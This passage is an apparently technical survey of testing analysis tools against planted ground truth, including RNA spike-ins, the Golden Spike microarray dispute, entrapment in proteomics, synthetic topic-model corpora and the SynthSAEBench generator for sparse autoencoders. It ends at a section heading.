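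Leshkowitz and colleagues measured how much two other properties, a transcript's length and its content of the bases G and C, affect measured expression. For the planted mouse transcripts with no planted isoforms, a model based mainly on the amount added and the day of the sample explained 87% of the variation in measured expression. Adding the two properties raised this slightly, to 91%.

Such an analysis compares spike-ins only with one another, so it cannot reveal a fault that they all share. For example, laboratories usually add spike-ins to RNA already extracted from cells. If extraction loses half of the native RNA, the spike-ins are unaffected, and comparing them with one another will not show the loss.

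If a protocol captures a spike-in half as well as native RNA in every tube, estimates of absolute amounts will be wrong, but the ratio between two tubes will still be right. Pine and colleagues similarly found from their dose-response curves that different transcripts present in equal amounts could give quite different signals, while the ratio for any one transcript across samples was accurate in the middle of the range.

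### The Golden Spike dispute

Early spike-in data for Affymetrix microarrays contained few planted molecules. One widely used set, described in *Background correction using dinucleotide affinities improves the performance of GCRMA*, had 42 transcripts, so missing one lowered recall by more than two percentage points. The composition of the surrounding native RNA was also unknown, which made false positives hard to count.

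Choe, Boutros and colleagues (2005), in *Preferred analysis methods for Affymetrix GeneChips*, used no native RNA. They made 3,860 fruit-fly RNAs and combined them into a control sample and a "spike" sample. In the spike sample, 1,309 of the RNAs were at least 1.2 times as concentrated as in the control, and the other 2,551 had the same concentration in both samples. They measured each sample on three chips. Each chip had 14,010 probe sets, which are groups of probes that each measure one RNA. More than 10,000 of these were "empty", meaning that neither sample contained RNA that matched them. Other researchers later called the data the Golden Spike.

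Choe and colleagues processed the data in about 150 ways, trying every compatible combination of popular options at each step. Three choices mattered most:

- **Stray binding.** RNA also sticks to probes that it does not match. Each Affymetrix probe has a partner with one wrong base, which gives an estimate of this stray signal. The correction in Affymetrix's own MAS 5.0 software worked best.
- **A second normalisation.** Results improved when the analyst rescaled the finished expression values so that the typical change was zero at every level of brightness.
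- **The test statistic.** CyberT, which models a gene's noise as a function of its brightness, did better than an ordinary *t*-test.

The best combination found about 70% of the raised RNAs before its FDR reached 10%. It found about 95% of those that had more than doubled, but less than 30% of those raised less than 1.7-fold.

The spike sample contained more of many RNAs but did not contain less of any, so ordinary normalisation made the unchanged RNAs appear to fall. The procedure that Choe and colleagues recommended avoided this by normalising on the RNAs they knew from the experiment's design to be unchanged, which a biologist with a natural sample would not know.

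Three critical reanalyses appeared in 2006 and 2007. In one, Dabney and Storey looked at the *p*-values of the unchanged RNAs. For an RNA that does not change, a valid *p*-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about 127 of the 2,535 probe sets for unchanged RNAs should have had values below 0.05. The actual values were not evenly spread, so any FDR calculated from them would be wrong.

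Pearson (2008), in *A comprehensive re-analysis of the Golden Spike data*, summarises Irizarry and colleagues' objections to the design: the concentrations were unrealistically high, all the planted changes were increases, and the size of a change was confounded with the concentration of the RNA. A method that happened to suit bright spots could therefore appear good at detecting changes of a certain size. The consortium's Latin square avoids the last two problems.

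They also found that the unchanged RNAs had lower measured fold changes than the empty probe sets, although both should have shown no change. Schuster and colleagues (2007), in *Estimation and correction of non-specific binding in a large-scale spike-in experiment*, attributed the difference to stray binding. The two samples contained different amounts of labelled RNA, so different amounts stuck to probes that matched none of it.

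Suppose stray binding makes the empty probe sets 30% brighter in the spike sample. The large majority of probe sets on the chip are empty, so normalisation uses their brightness as the baseline for "no change" and divides every reading in that sample by 1.3. An unchanged RNA then appears at 0.77 of its control value. An RNA that really rose 1.2-fold appears at 0.92, so the program reports a fall. Hejblum and colleagues later found a similar fault in Li and colleagues' planted RNA counts.

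Gaile and Miecznikowski reexamined the *p*-values in 2007 and found that their distribution depended on the brightness of the probe sets. They concluded that the data were unsuitable for comparing methods of controlling the FDR.

By then, several groups had used the Golden Spike to promote their own methods, with contradictory results. Choe and colleagues ranked a modified MAS 5.0 ahead of RMA, a popular rival that ignores the mismatched probes. Hochreiter and colleagues ranked RMA ahead of the standard MAS 5.0, and their own method, FARMS, ahead of both. Chen and colleagues reported that two further methods beat all of these. Pearson traced the disagreements to differences in analysis choices, such as the test statistic, the normalisation and whether a fall counted as a correct detection.

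Chen and colleagues had counted a change in either direction as a detection and had included the empty probe sets among their negatives. Pearson showed how misleading these choices could be by repeating the analysis for the RNAs raised 1.2-fold and separating reported increases from decreases. The methods that had appeared strongest were mainly reporting decreases, although every planted change was an increase. When only the unchanged RNAs were used as negatives, most methods were barely better than guessing at this fold change.

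Pearson accepted most of the criticisms but thought the data could still serve a narrower purpose. A researcher who can follow up only 50 genes needs a good ranking, and uneven *p*-values do not affect a ranking. He therefore recommended comparing methods by how they rank raised RNAs against unchanged ones, leaving out the empty probe sets. He added that nobody knew whether the uneven *p*-values were peculiar to this experiment, and cited work suggesting that they might be common in microarray data. If so, the critics had mistaken a real problem, reproduced by the Golden Spike, for an artefact.

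Pearson's defence is reasonable for rankings, but it does not justify following the original recommendations in full, because they relied on knowing which RNAs were unchanged. Halfon, one of the original researchers, later helped build a replacement dataset, described in Zhu, Miecznikowski and Halfon (2010), *Preferred analysis methods for Affymetrix GeneChips. II*. It used 18 chips and more than 5,700 RNAs, and balanced both the total amount of RNA and the numbers of increases and decreases.

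### Spike-ins as a yardstick for native genes

Biologists also use spike-ins to correct measurements of native genes, because sequencing counts are relative. Quinn, Erb and colleagues (2019) explain in *A field guide for the compositional analysis of any-omics data* that a machine reads a limited number of fragments, so doubling the RNA in a sample does not double the counts. Most normalisation methods correct for this by assuming that the majority of genes are unchanged. The assumption fails for cells with high levels of the protein c-Myc, which raises the output of about 90% of genes.

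A constant amount of spike-in can reveal such a change. In a hypothetical experiment, sample 1 has 900 units of native RNA and sample 2 has 1,800. The laboratory adds 100 units of spike-in to each and reads a million fragments.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Native reads | 900,000 | 947,368 |
| Spike-in reads | 100,000 | 52,632 |
| Native reads per spike-in read | 9 | 18 |

The native counts alone suggest a rise of 5%, but the ratio in the last row shows the true doubling. But the correction depends on adding the right amount of spike-in. If the laboratory accidentally added 80 units to sample 2, the ratio would be 22.5 and all of the native genes, which number in the thousands, would appear to have risen 2.5-fold.

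Risso and colleagues (2014), in *Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples*, concluded that the ERCC transcripts were too unreliable for such rescaling, partly because the proportion of reads from them fluctuated widely between samples. They proposed using the transcripts instead to estimate unwanted technical variation and remove it from the native genes' data.

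Tran and Might replied that the spike-in share should fluctuate if the spike-ins are working. In the example above, it falls from 10% to about 5% because the native RNA has doubled, not because of an error. They did find that the laboratory protocol had uneven effects, so they never mixed protocols within a data set. They assembled 15 data sets this way, from humans, rats, mice, frogs and flies. In all of them, the counts of the more abundant ERCC transcripts rose and fell together.

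They then used the spike-ins as ground truth to grade normalisation methods. Their score, *cdev*, compares the scaling factor that a method gives each sample with the factor implied by the spike-ins. If a method's factors for three samples are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 times the correct ones, *cdev* is 1.2/0.9, or 1.33. A method scores a perfect 1 if its factors are all correct or all off by the same proportion. None of the six common methods they tested made spike-in levels agree across samples in real data. In rat tissues, the raw counts were closer to the spike-in standard than the normalised counts.

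The reply answers the objection about fluctuating proportions, but the grading is still valid only if every tube received and retained the same amount of spike-in. If a tube received too little, a method that scaled its native genes correctly would get a bad *cdev*. Agreement among the spike-ins cannot rule this out, because they all come from the same mix and a pipetting error changes them together. Comparing replicate tubes of one RNA sample is a better check. Their native RNA is identical, so the spike-in share should be constant, and any variation beyond chance is an error in the spike-ins. After Tran and Might removed spike-in transcripts with too few reads, only 7 to 37 of the 92 remained in each data set.

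Quinn and colleagues prefer to avoid the problem by measuring each gene relative to a chosen reference inside the sample, such as the average gene or a gene of known importance. This requires no spike-in, but researchers can then tell only whether a gene rose more than the reference did, not whether the cell's total output doubled.

### Planted cell types, species and isoforms

In all these tests, the program had a list of the molecules it might find. In other experiments, researchers plant groups or sequences that a program has to discover without such a list.

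Single-cell sequencing measures gene activity in thousands of individual cells, and clustering programs sort the cells into types. Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking single cell RNA-sequencing analysis pipelines using mixture control experiments*, planted the types by mixing cells from as many as five human cancer cell lines. Genetic differences between the lines identify each cell's line independently of its gene activity, so a tester can count the clusters that combine two lines and the lines that a program has split. The researchers also mixed cells or RNA in known proportions to create "pseudo-cells" intermediate between the lines, which can test programs that arrange cells along a gradual path. They ran 3,913 combinations of methods on 14 data sets and found that different combinations suited different data and tasks.

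Cell lines from different patients are relatively easy to tell apart because they usually differ in the activity of many genes. Two closely related types of immune cell in one person may differ much less. The cell-line labels also don't record real differences within a line. Cells in the same line may be at different stages of division, and the test counts separating them as an error.

Microbiologists use mock communities, which are mixtures of known species in known amounts. One common product contains eight bacteria and two yeasts. They sequence the mixture and check whether a program reports the right species in the right proportions, and no others. If the mixture contains whole cells rather than purified DNA, the test also covers breaking the cells open, which is harder for some species than for others.

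McLaren, Willis and Callahan (2019), in *Consistent and correctable bias in metagenomic sequencing experiments*, found that a protocol over-counts one species relative to another by a roughly constant factor. If a mock community with equal amounts of species A and B gives four reads of A for each read of B, then a natural sample with four times as much B as A will appear to contain equal amounts of both. Dividing the reads of A by four corrects this. The mock community gives no correction factor for species it did not contain, and most natural samples contain many such species.

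Leshkowitz and colleagues used planted isoforms to test programs that assemble transcripts from reads. Trinity, which works without a reference genome, reconstructed 34 of the 47 planted mouse transcripts almost completely, recovered ten in part, and placed the other three inside sequences about twice the correct length. It also produced 1.2 million transcripts, far more than the tens of thousands in the usual catalogues, and the planted set could be used to check only 47 of them.

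Cufflinks, which assembles transcripts using the mouse genome, recovered all 47. It also proposed 150 other transcripts at the same places in the genome, and many of these are probably errors because the cells hardly express those genes. Some of the 47 may have come from a catalogue of known transcripts rather than from the assembly, because the researchers merged the assembled results with a catalogue to which they had added the 47.

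### Controls for direct RNA sequencing and protein searches

Ordinary RNA sequencing copies RNA into DNA before reading it, and the copies lose the small chemical modifications that cells make to RNA. Direct RNA sequencing pulls the RNA molecule itself through a tiny pore and measures changes in an electric current. About five bases affect the current at any moment, and a modified base changes it slightly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Nanopore direct RNA sequencing and the epitranscriptome* that software can now identify up to eight types of modification. They distinguish what can be seen directly in the current from what software infers, and call for benchmarks and independent confirmation.

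The older spike-ins are useful here mainly as negative controls. RNA made in a test tube from the four standard bases has no modifications, so any that the software reports are false. Even a low error rate on such a control can matter when unmodified sites far outnumber modified ones. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1% of unmodified sites and finds 80% of modified ones. In a sample with a million unmodified sites and 20,000 modified ones, it would report 10,000 false sites and 16,000 true ones, so 38% of its output would be wrong.

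To measure recall, a tester needs molecules with a modification at a known position. Five bases can form 1,024 different sequences, and a modification may be easier to detect in some than in others. A few synthetic molecules therefore cannot establish a general recall rate.

Spike-ins work in much the same way for measuring amounts. *A systematic benchmark of Nanopore long-read RNA sequencing for transcript-level analysis in human cell lines* (Chen, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) covers seven cell lines sequenced with five protocols, including direct RNA sequencing. The experiment included several sets of spike-ins, so the protocols can be compared on isoforms of known concentration.

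Protein researchers measure false discoveries by planting answers they know are wrong. They break proteins into short pieces called peptides, and a program searches a database for the peptide that best explains each measurement. In an entrapment test, the database also includes peptides from a species that is not in the sample. The program treats these like any other candidates, but every match to one of them is wrong.

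Suppose the tester adds as many foreign peptides as there were original candidates. The program returns 10,000 peptides at a claimed FDR of 1%, and 100 of them are foreign. A wrong match should land on an original candidate about as often as on a foreign one, so there are probably another 100 errors among the original candidates. The estimated share of false discoveries is therefore 2%. In general, if the database has *r* foreign peptides for each original one, the estimate is

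*E*(1 + 1/*r*)/*N*

where *E* is the number of foreign peptides in the output and *N* is the size of the output.

Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis using entrapment*, found that researchers had often used the simple share of foreign peptides (1% in this example) as evidence that a program met its target, although that share is only a lower bound on the error rate. When they applied valid estimates to programs for data-independent acquisition, a technique that fragments many peptides at once, none consistently met its target for peptides.

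Entrapment has a version of the commutability problem. The error-rate estimate assumes that an incorrect match is as likely to involve a foreign peptide as an original candidate. If the foreign peptides differ too much from those in the sample, fewer incorrect matches involve them and the estimate is too low.

### What the added molecules can stand for

Spike-ins are most useful when the tester can vary the property of interest by adding more or less of a molecule. A series of known amounts shows where detection begins and where the signal stops rising in proportion to the amount. This helps biologists interpret negative results. In the mouse experiment, DESeq2 missed every planted difference below 1 attomole per microlitre, so its failure to flag an equally rare native gene would have been poor evidence that the gene was unchanged.

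Spike-in results are weak evidence of how well a tool finds structure that none of the planted molecules has. The ERCC transcripts have no alternative isoforms, so they could not have exposed the failures with isoforms at any concentration. They also can't test a program that looks for groups of genes regulated together, because researchers set the amount of each spike-in by pipette and the spike-ins don't affect one another as genes in a cell do. Researchers have to test those programs on separate gene-network benchmarks.

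## Synthetic text with known topics

Groups of words that occur together are much easier to plant than groups of genes that vary together, because a short program can generate the text and record the topic behind every word.

### Text drawn from the model under test

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan published in 2003. It treats each document as if an author had first chosen a mixture of topics, such as 70% neuroscience and 30% mathematics. For each word, the author then picks a topic from the mixture and a word from that topic. The mixtures follow a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how mixed the documents are. With a small α, most documents are almost entirely about one topic. Real authors don't write this way, but a computer can follow these steps to generate text.

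Griffiths and Steyvers (2004), in *Finding scientific topics*, used synthetic documents with known topics to test Gibbs sampling as a new way of fitting LDA. The "documents" were 2,000 images of 5 × 5 pixels. Each pixel stood for a word, and its brightness showed how many times the word occurred. The ten planted topics were horizontal and vertical bars. For each image, the generator drew a mixture of topics with α = 1 and then drew 100 pixels from that mixture. In most of the resulting images, a person could not easily see any bars. Gibbs sampling and two older fitting methods all recovered the bars, and Gibbs sampling was the fastest.

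All three methods fitted LDA with α fixed at 1, the value used to generate the documents. Because the documents were generated under LDA's own assumptions, the test could expose a bug or a poor search procedure but not a fault in LDA itself. Griffiths and Steyvers wrote that judging the methods would take larger tests on real text. Tests on synthetic text were still common. Shi and colleagues list 14 earlier studies that used it, seven of which drew it directly from LDA.

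Arora, Ge and colleagues (2012) generated more realistic text in *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees*. They fitted a model with 100 topics to 295,000 *New York Times* articles and another to 1,100 abstracts from a machine-learning conference, then generated new documents from the fitted topics. The planted topics therefore had the word frequencies of real newspaper topics. But this kind of model had already found those topics, so anything it had missed in the newspaper was also missing from the test.

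An experiment by Arora and colleagues shows how much a tool gains when its assumptions hold. Their algorithms look for anchor words, which occur in only one topic. If "shortstop" occurs only in the baseball topic, every document that contains it is at least partly about baseball, and the words around it help to reveal the rest of the topic. The topics fitted to real text did not all have anchor words, so an earlier algorithm called Recover made errors even with the exact word statistics that infinitely many documents would provide. The researchers then added an artificial anchor word to each topic, as probable as the topic's most common word. Recover's error fell to zero, and the errors of two newer algorithms came close to zero.

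They also planted correlated topics, since articles on economics are more likely to discuss politics than cooking. Every algorithm did worse as the correlation rose, and Recover did worst. In this case, the weakness carried over to real documents. Recover failed outright on the conference abstracts, and on the newspaper articles it gave held-out text a noticeably lower probability than the other algorithms did.

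### A generator with adjustable structure

Shi and colleagues wanted to control how strong the planted topics were. Their generator works as follows:

1. It divides the vocabulary into topical words and stopwords, which are words like "the" and "and" that occur in texts on any subject.
2. It fixes *P*(*w*), the frequency of each word in the whole corpus, and the number of topical words per topic.
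3. It assigns each topical word at random to one home topic, and each document to one main topic. A topic's share of the corpus, *P*(*t*), is the combined frequency of its words as a share of all topical words.
4. It calculates how often each topic uses each word, *P*(*w*|*t*), and how much of each document belongs to each topic, *P*(*t*|*d*).
5. For each position in a document, it draws a topic and then a word from that topic, and records both.

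The formulas in step 4 contain a structure parameter *c* between 0 and 1. For topical words they are:

*P*(*w*|*t*) = *c* · *P*(*w*)/*P*(*t*) + (1 − *c*) · *P*(*w*) if *t* is the word's home topic, and (1 − *c*) · *P*(*w*) if it is not

*P*(*t*|*d*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) · *P*(*t*) if *t* is the document's main topic, and (1 − *c*) · *P*(*t*) if it is not

Stopwords have probability *P*(*w*) in every topic. At *c* = 1, each topic uses only its own words and each document has only one topic. At *c* = 0, the words are random. A tester can set *c* separately for words and documents, but Shi and colleagues used one value for both.

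Suppose there are ten equal topics and 1,000 equally frequent words, with no stopwords. Then *P*(*w*) is 0.001 and *P*(*t*) is 0.1. At *c* = 0.7, a word's probability in its home topic is 0.7 × 0.001/0.1 + 0.3 × 0.001, or 0.0073.

| | *c* = 0.7 | *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a word in its home topic | 0.0073 | 0.0037 |
| Probability of the word in any other topic | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
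| Ratio of the two | 24 | 5 |
| Main topic's share of a document | 73% | 37% |
| Words per 100 whose home is the main topic | 54 | 18 |

A topic model's only input is the words, so the last row measures the signal available to it. Chance alone would give 10 such words per 100. The surplus is 44 words at *c* = 0.7 but only 8 at *c* = 0.3. It falls steeply because it depends on *c*², since lowering *c* loosens both the link from a document to its topic and the link from the topic to its words.

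To imitate real text more closely, the generator can make word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the *r*-th most common word has a frequency proportional to *r*^−γ, with γ above 1. It can also make words bursty, meaning that a word becomes more likely once it has occurred in a document. It does this by drawing a fresh version of each topic for every document, from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the original topic. A lower concentration parameter makes the text burstier. With a concentration of 100, a word with a 0.73% chance of being drawn from a topic has, once drawn, a 1.7% chance on the next draw from that topic in the same document. Shi and colleagues' experiments did not test the effect of burstiness.

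### Scoring every word

Shi and colleagues score each algorithm by the normalised mutual information between the planted and inferred word labels. When *c* is below 1, no tool can label every word correctly, so none can get a perfect score. Suppose a document's main topic is A and it contains a word whose home is topic B. At *c* = 0.7, the generator may have drawn the word from A, with probability 0.73 × 0.0003, or from B, with probability 0.03 × 0.0073. These probabilities are equal, so the two cases cannot be told apart from the text. Even a tool given all the formulas could label at most 73% of the words correctly at *c* = 0.7, and 37% at *c* = 0.3. A tool can reach both figures by giving every word its document's main topic, but its mutual information score would be only 0.49 at *c* = 0.7 and 0.11 at *c* = 0.3.

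The score also penalises a tool for splitting topics. With two planted topics of equal size, a tool that labels everything correctly scores 1. If it splits one topic in half, its labels are just as informative about the planted topics, but the score falls to 0.8. Splitting each of ten equal topics into ten equal parts would lower a perfect score to 0.67.

### What four algorithms recovered

For their main experiment, Shi and colleagues generated corpora of 10,000 documents, each 100 words long, with ten equal topics and a vocabulary of 1,000 equally frequent words. They tested four algorithms. Two were programs that fit LDA, MALLET with Gibbs sampling and gensim with variational Bayes, a faster approximation. The user must choose the number of topics for both programs, while the hierarchical Dirichlet process (HDP) and TopicMapping estimate it.

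All four scored zero when *c* was below about 0.3. Shi and colleagues call this an undetectable region, by analogy with the detection threshold in networks. They tested corpora of only one size, and longer documents or a larger collection might move the boundary. Even perfect knowledge of every document's main topic would score only about 0.1 near the boundary, so there is also little to find there. TopicMapping still returned topics from the least structured corpora, but it overfitted them and returned the wrong number of topics.

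Above the boundary, TopicMapping was the most accurate. The LDA programs were at a disadvantage because Shi and colleagues had set them to look for 100 topics, a common choice for real corpora. Both improved substantially when set to look for ten. Choosing too few topics also usually made them less accurate. Some of the drop in score from choosing 100 may come from the scoring formula, which gives a lower score when a topic is split, even if a user wouldn't mind getting three baseball topics instead of one.

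TopicMapping found the correct number of topics even in moderately structured text. HDP usually found too many, and its error grew as the planted structure became clearer. When Shi and colleagues ran HDP twice on the same corpus, the two sets of labels agreed relatively poorly, which suggests that it was splitting the planted topics arbitrarily. A user with natural text can't rely on HDP's topic count but can detect the instability by running HDP again.

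A tool may make the same mistake every time, so stable output does not show that the topics are right. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) treats stability and correctness as separate questions. It generates 50 corpora from the same known topics and runs LDA 50 times on each, shuffling the documents between runs. But it also generates the text from LDA and assumes the number of topics is known, so any recovery rate it measures applies to unusually favourable conditions.

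### How default settings decided the answer

MALLET and gensim fit the same model, but with their default settings they gave quite different answers at *c* = 0.7. Gibbs sampling shows what the settings do. The program goes through the text many times and reassigns each word to a topic, with a probability proportional to

(*n*(*w*,*t*) + β)/(*n*(*t*) + *V*β) × (*n*(*d*,*t*) + α)

Here *n*(*w*,*t*) is how often the word currently has topic *t* in the corpus, *n*(*t*) is the number of words with that topic, *n*(*d*,*t*) is the number of those in the same document, and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. With a small β, a word is very unlikely to be assigned a topic that it does not already have elsewhere, so each word tends to settle in one topic. A small α has the same effect on documents.

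| Program | Default α (ten topics) | Default β | Inferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MALLET | 0.5 | 0.01 | Each word belongs to one topic, and documents are mixed |
| gensim | 0.1 | 0.1 | Each document has one topic, and topics share words |

The planted text had documents that mixed topics and topics that shared words, so neither MALLET nor gensim identified the topics correctly. When Shi and colleagues ran MALLET with gensim's settings, the two programs produced almost identical results. With MALLET's settings, gensim found almost nothing. Running the programs ten times as long made no difference.

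The generator's formulas explain why the settings mattered so much. Words and documents have separate parameters, but the probability of a word in a document depends only on their product. Setting both to 0.7 gives 0.49, and so does setting either one to 1 and the other to 0.49. In all three cases, a document takes about 54 of every 100 words from its main topic's list. When one parameter is 1, either each topic uses only its own words and the main topic makes up 54% of the document, or the document has only one topic, which takes 54% of its words from its own list. MALLET and gensim found roughly these two solutions, which fit the text exactly as well as the planted one does. As with the size and tint of the discs in the disentanglement example, no one could tell from any amount of text which description the tester had used. It is therefore unfair to blame the programs for missing the planted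 mixture, though the experiment does show that default settings can determine a result.

### The comparison with real text

Shi and colleagues then tested whether these results apply to real documents. The words in real documents have no topic labels, so they scored the algorithms on whole documents. They compared each document's most probable topic with a category assigned by people, again using normalised mutual information.

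Their first real corpus was 20 Newsgroups, about 18,800 posts from 20 online discussion groups. About 43% of its words are stopwords, and the researchers removed varying fractions of them at random. The algorithms generally did better with fewer stopwords. The researchers found the same pattern in a synthetic corpus with *c* = 0.7 and varying numbers of stopwords when they scored the results by document.

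On the synthetic corpus, word-level scores showed a difference between the LDA programs that document-level scores did not. Gensim labelled most stopwords as common to all topics, while MALLET assigned them to particular topics. In a hypothetical 100-word post about hockey with 40 stopwords, one program might label every word as hockey, while another labels 60 words as hockey and puts the stopwords in a topic headed by "the" and "and". Hockey is the most probable topic either way, so both programs get a perfect document score, although a person reading the second program's topics would notice the difference immediately. The researchers could not check for the same difference in 20 Newsgroups because it has no word labels.

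To test the effect of document length, the researchers used titles and abstracts of 40,526 scientific articles from seven academic areas in the Web of Science, a database of research papers. They removed the stopwords and kept only the first part of each text, varying its length. All the algorithms did better on longer texts, and their ranking hardly changed. A synthetic corpus with ten topics produced the same improvement and ranking, whether the algorithms were scored by document or by word.

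Almost any algorithm would do better with longer documents and fewer uninformative words, so agreement on these trends is weak evidence of transfer. The matching ranking is better evidence, since four algorithms can be ranked in 24 ways. But the ranking comes from a single collection, and scores on the same abstracts at different lengths aren't independent tests.

The synthetic corpora also resembled the real ones only loosely. The counterpart to 20 Newsgroups had 40 topics and documents of 100 words, while the real posts have 20 categories and average about 200 words. Shi and colleagues got similar results with *c* at 0.6 and 0.8. This is encouraging for someone who doesn't know how structured a real corpus is, but it could also mean that these particular trends are easy to reproduce.

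They had compared the four algorithms on eight other corpora of real text, made by filtering four collections in two ways each. The ranking differed from one corpus to another, so no single synthetic ranking can hold for all eight. Stopwords and length might explain some of the differences, since one corpus was 20 Newsgroups without stopwords and another was the Web of Science abstracts cut to 20 words. But four of the eight were collections of Reuters news stories, with between 4 and 54 categories, and the experiments do not explain the algorithms' performance on those.

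Human categories are also an imperfect stand-in for topics. 20 Newsgroups has separate groups for PC hardware and Mac hardware. An algorithm that merged them into one hardware topic would score lower, even if the posts use much the same vocabulary. Shi and colleagues note that researchers in other fields have found surprisingly little support for the assumption that such labels match the structure in the data.

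Finally, the best performer, TopicMapping, came from the same research group as the test. Luís Amaral is the senior author of the new framework and co-authored the 2015 paper that introduced TopicMapping. That paper had already tested TopicMapping on text whose topics did not overlap, and the new generator likewise assigns each topical word to only one topic. In real text, a word such as "bank" may belong to both finance and rivers. The generator may therefore favour TopicMapping, which could be tested simply by assigning some words to two topics.

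### Planting topics with real sentences

Many newer topic models use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained neural network computes to represent a passage's meaning. BERTopic, for example, groups documents with similar embeddings. Text made by drawing words at random is a poor test of these models because it contains no sentences whose meaning an embedding could represent.

*Sentence-Level Topic Modeling with Lexical and Contextual Evidence* (Granese, Villata and Bouveyron, 2026) creates documents with known sentence topics by splicing real articles together. Each document has 20 sentences, with 12 from an article on the dominant topic and eight split equally among articles on the remaining topics. The articles come from BBC News, 20 Newsgroups and Wikipedia, and each sentence is labeled with the category of its source. For each test, the researchers made 700 such documents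 and had each model assign a topic to every sentence.

LDA, BERTopic and a neural relative of LDA called ETM all scored close to zero, and only slightly higher when documents contained more topics. Granese and colleagues attribute this to how they built the documents. BERTopic, for instance, gives all the sentences in a document the same topic, so it can't follow a change of subject. The table shows what such a tool would score if it identified every document's dominant topic correctly. It uses the adjusted Rand index, one of the study's two measures, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

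| Topics per document | Sentences from each topic | Best score with one topic per document |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 and 8 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 12, 4 and 4 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 12, then 2 from each of 4 topics | 0.25 |
| 9 | 12, then 1 from each of 8 topics | 0.30 |

With two topics, the design alone explains a score near zero. With nine, BERTopic could have scored 0.30, so its low score means it mostly failed to identify the dominant topics too. One likely reason is that every document in a corpus contains all of that corpus's topics, which leaves little difference between documents for an algorithm to learn from. In Shi and colleagues' notation, a document split 60–40 between two topics has a structure parameter of only 0.2.

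The researchers' own model, SentenceETM, assigns a topic to each sentence using both its words and its embedding. Its average score was higher than that of every other model in the main comparison in all 31 combinations of categories, with median leads of about 0.03 to 0.2. The test requires one topic per sentence, which is what SentenceETM was designed to produce, so it favours the model much as the bars favoured LDA. SentenceLDA, which also works on sentences, was usually the closest rival.

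In an additional experiment on BBC News, SentenceETM scored about 0.30 with words alone and 0.62 to 0.66 with both words and embeddings. The combined scores were only 0.01 to 0.08 higher than those with embeddings alone, so most of SentenceETM's success depended on what the embedding network had learned from other text before the test.

The answer key is also less certain than in generated text. Granese and colleagues cite a sentence from an article about Leonardo DiCaprio: "It's what I want to do for the rest of my life." Its topic in the key is entertainment, but nothing in the sentence indicates that. All the models did worst on 20 Newsgroups, where many sentences are digressions or quotations. Some of the apparent errors there may be errors in the key.

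Planted tests are harder to design for tools that ask a large language model to propose topics. 20 Newsgroups and its category names may well have been in the model's training data, in which case the model could reproduce the correct topics from memory. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025) compares two such tools, TopicGPT and LLooM, with LDA in a user study. The paper describes existing automatic scores as unreliable and therefore uses a synthetic experiment, but only to choose which traditional topic model to include.

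## Synthetic activations with known features

An SAE takes only activation vectors as input, so a tester can generate them directly from planted features instead of running text through a network.

### From toy models to a large generator

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied superposition in very small networks. They trained each network to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then restore the list. If many features were active at once, the network kept only the most important ones, but if features were rarely active, it stored more of them than it had dimensions. For example, it could fit five features into two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a pentagon.

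The pentagon shows that superposition works only if features are rarely active together. Neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.31, and directions two corners apart have −0.81. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so the network can discard everything but the largest. But when features 1 and 3 are both active, their sum points at corner 2. The reading for feature 2, which is inactive, is then 0.62, while the readings for the two active features are only 0.19 each.

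In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) generated activations from known features and found that a simple autoencoder could recover those features if its training penalised the total activity of its latents. From the start, success on planted features was a poor guide to performance on real networks. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the result on generated data but notes that the original method had struggled on real models. In *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge presented further work from early 2023 in which results on generated and real data were more similar, but only for a tiny language model.

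Many later SAE studies used small custom generators, some with fewer than ten features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench so researchers could compare SAE designs on one large, standard set of planted features.

### How SynthSAEBench builds an activation

The first two steps happen once, and the others repeat for every example:

1. The generator draws 16,384 random directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions and adjusts them slightly to reduce their overlap. On average, a feature's closest neighbour then has a cosine similarity of about 0.15, which is an angle of 81 degrees.
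2. It gives each feature a probability of being active, from 40% for the most common down to 0.05%.
3. It draws a number for each feature from a standard bell curve and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a threshold. For a feature that should be active 5% of the time, the threshold is 1.645, because 5% of the curve lies above that value. Correlating the numbers makes the features occur together more or less often than chance.
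4. It draws a strength for each active feature, averaging 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest.
5. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 family trees. Each parent has four children, down to three levels below the root. A child switches off if its parent is inactive. If several children of one parent are on, the generator keeps one at random, and it scales that child's strength with the parent's.
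6. It multiplies each active direction by its strength and adds the results, together with a constant offset.

Suppose "animal" has an average strength of 5 but a strength of 5.5 in one example, where its children "dog" and "bird" are both active. The generator drops "bird" and multiplies the strength of "dog", say 4.8, by 5.5/5 to get 5.28. The activation is then 5.5 times the "animal" direction plus 5.28 times the "dog" direction, plus about 32 other terms, since an average of 34 features are active at once.

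The hierarchy would make child features rarer than intended, because a child stays on only when its parent is active, so the generator starts them at a higher rate. If a parent is active in 10% of examples and its child should be active in 2%, the generator first switches the child on in 20%. A further correction allows for children that are switched off in favor of a sibling.

The correlations from step 3 are weak in the standard version. The numbers for two features typically have a correlation of about +0.05 or -0.05. At +0.05, two features that are each active in 5% of examples occur together in about 0.31% of examples, compared with 0.25% by chance. The trees create much stronger dependence, because a child never occurs without its parent.

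Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Training one on 200 million examples takes them 15 to 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

### The mean correlation coefficient

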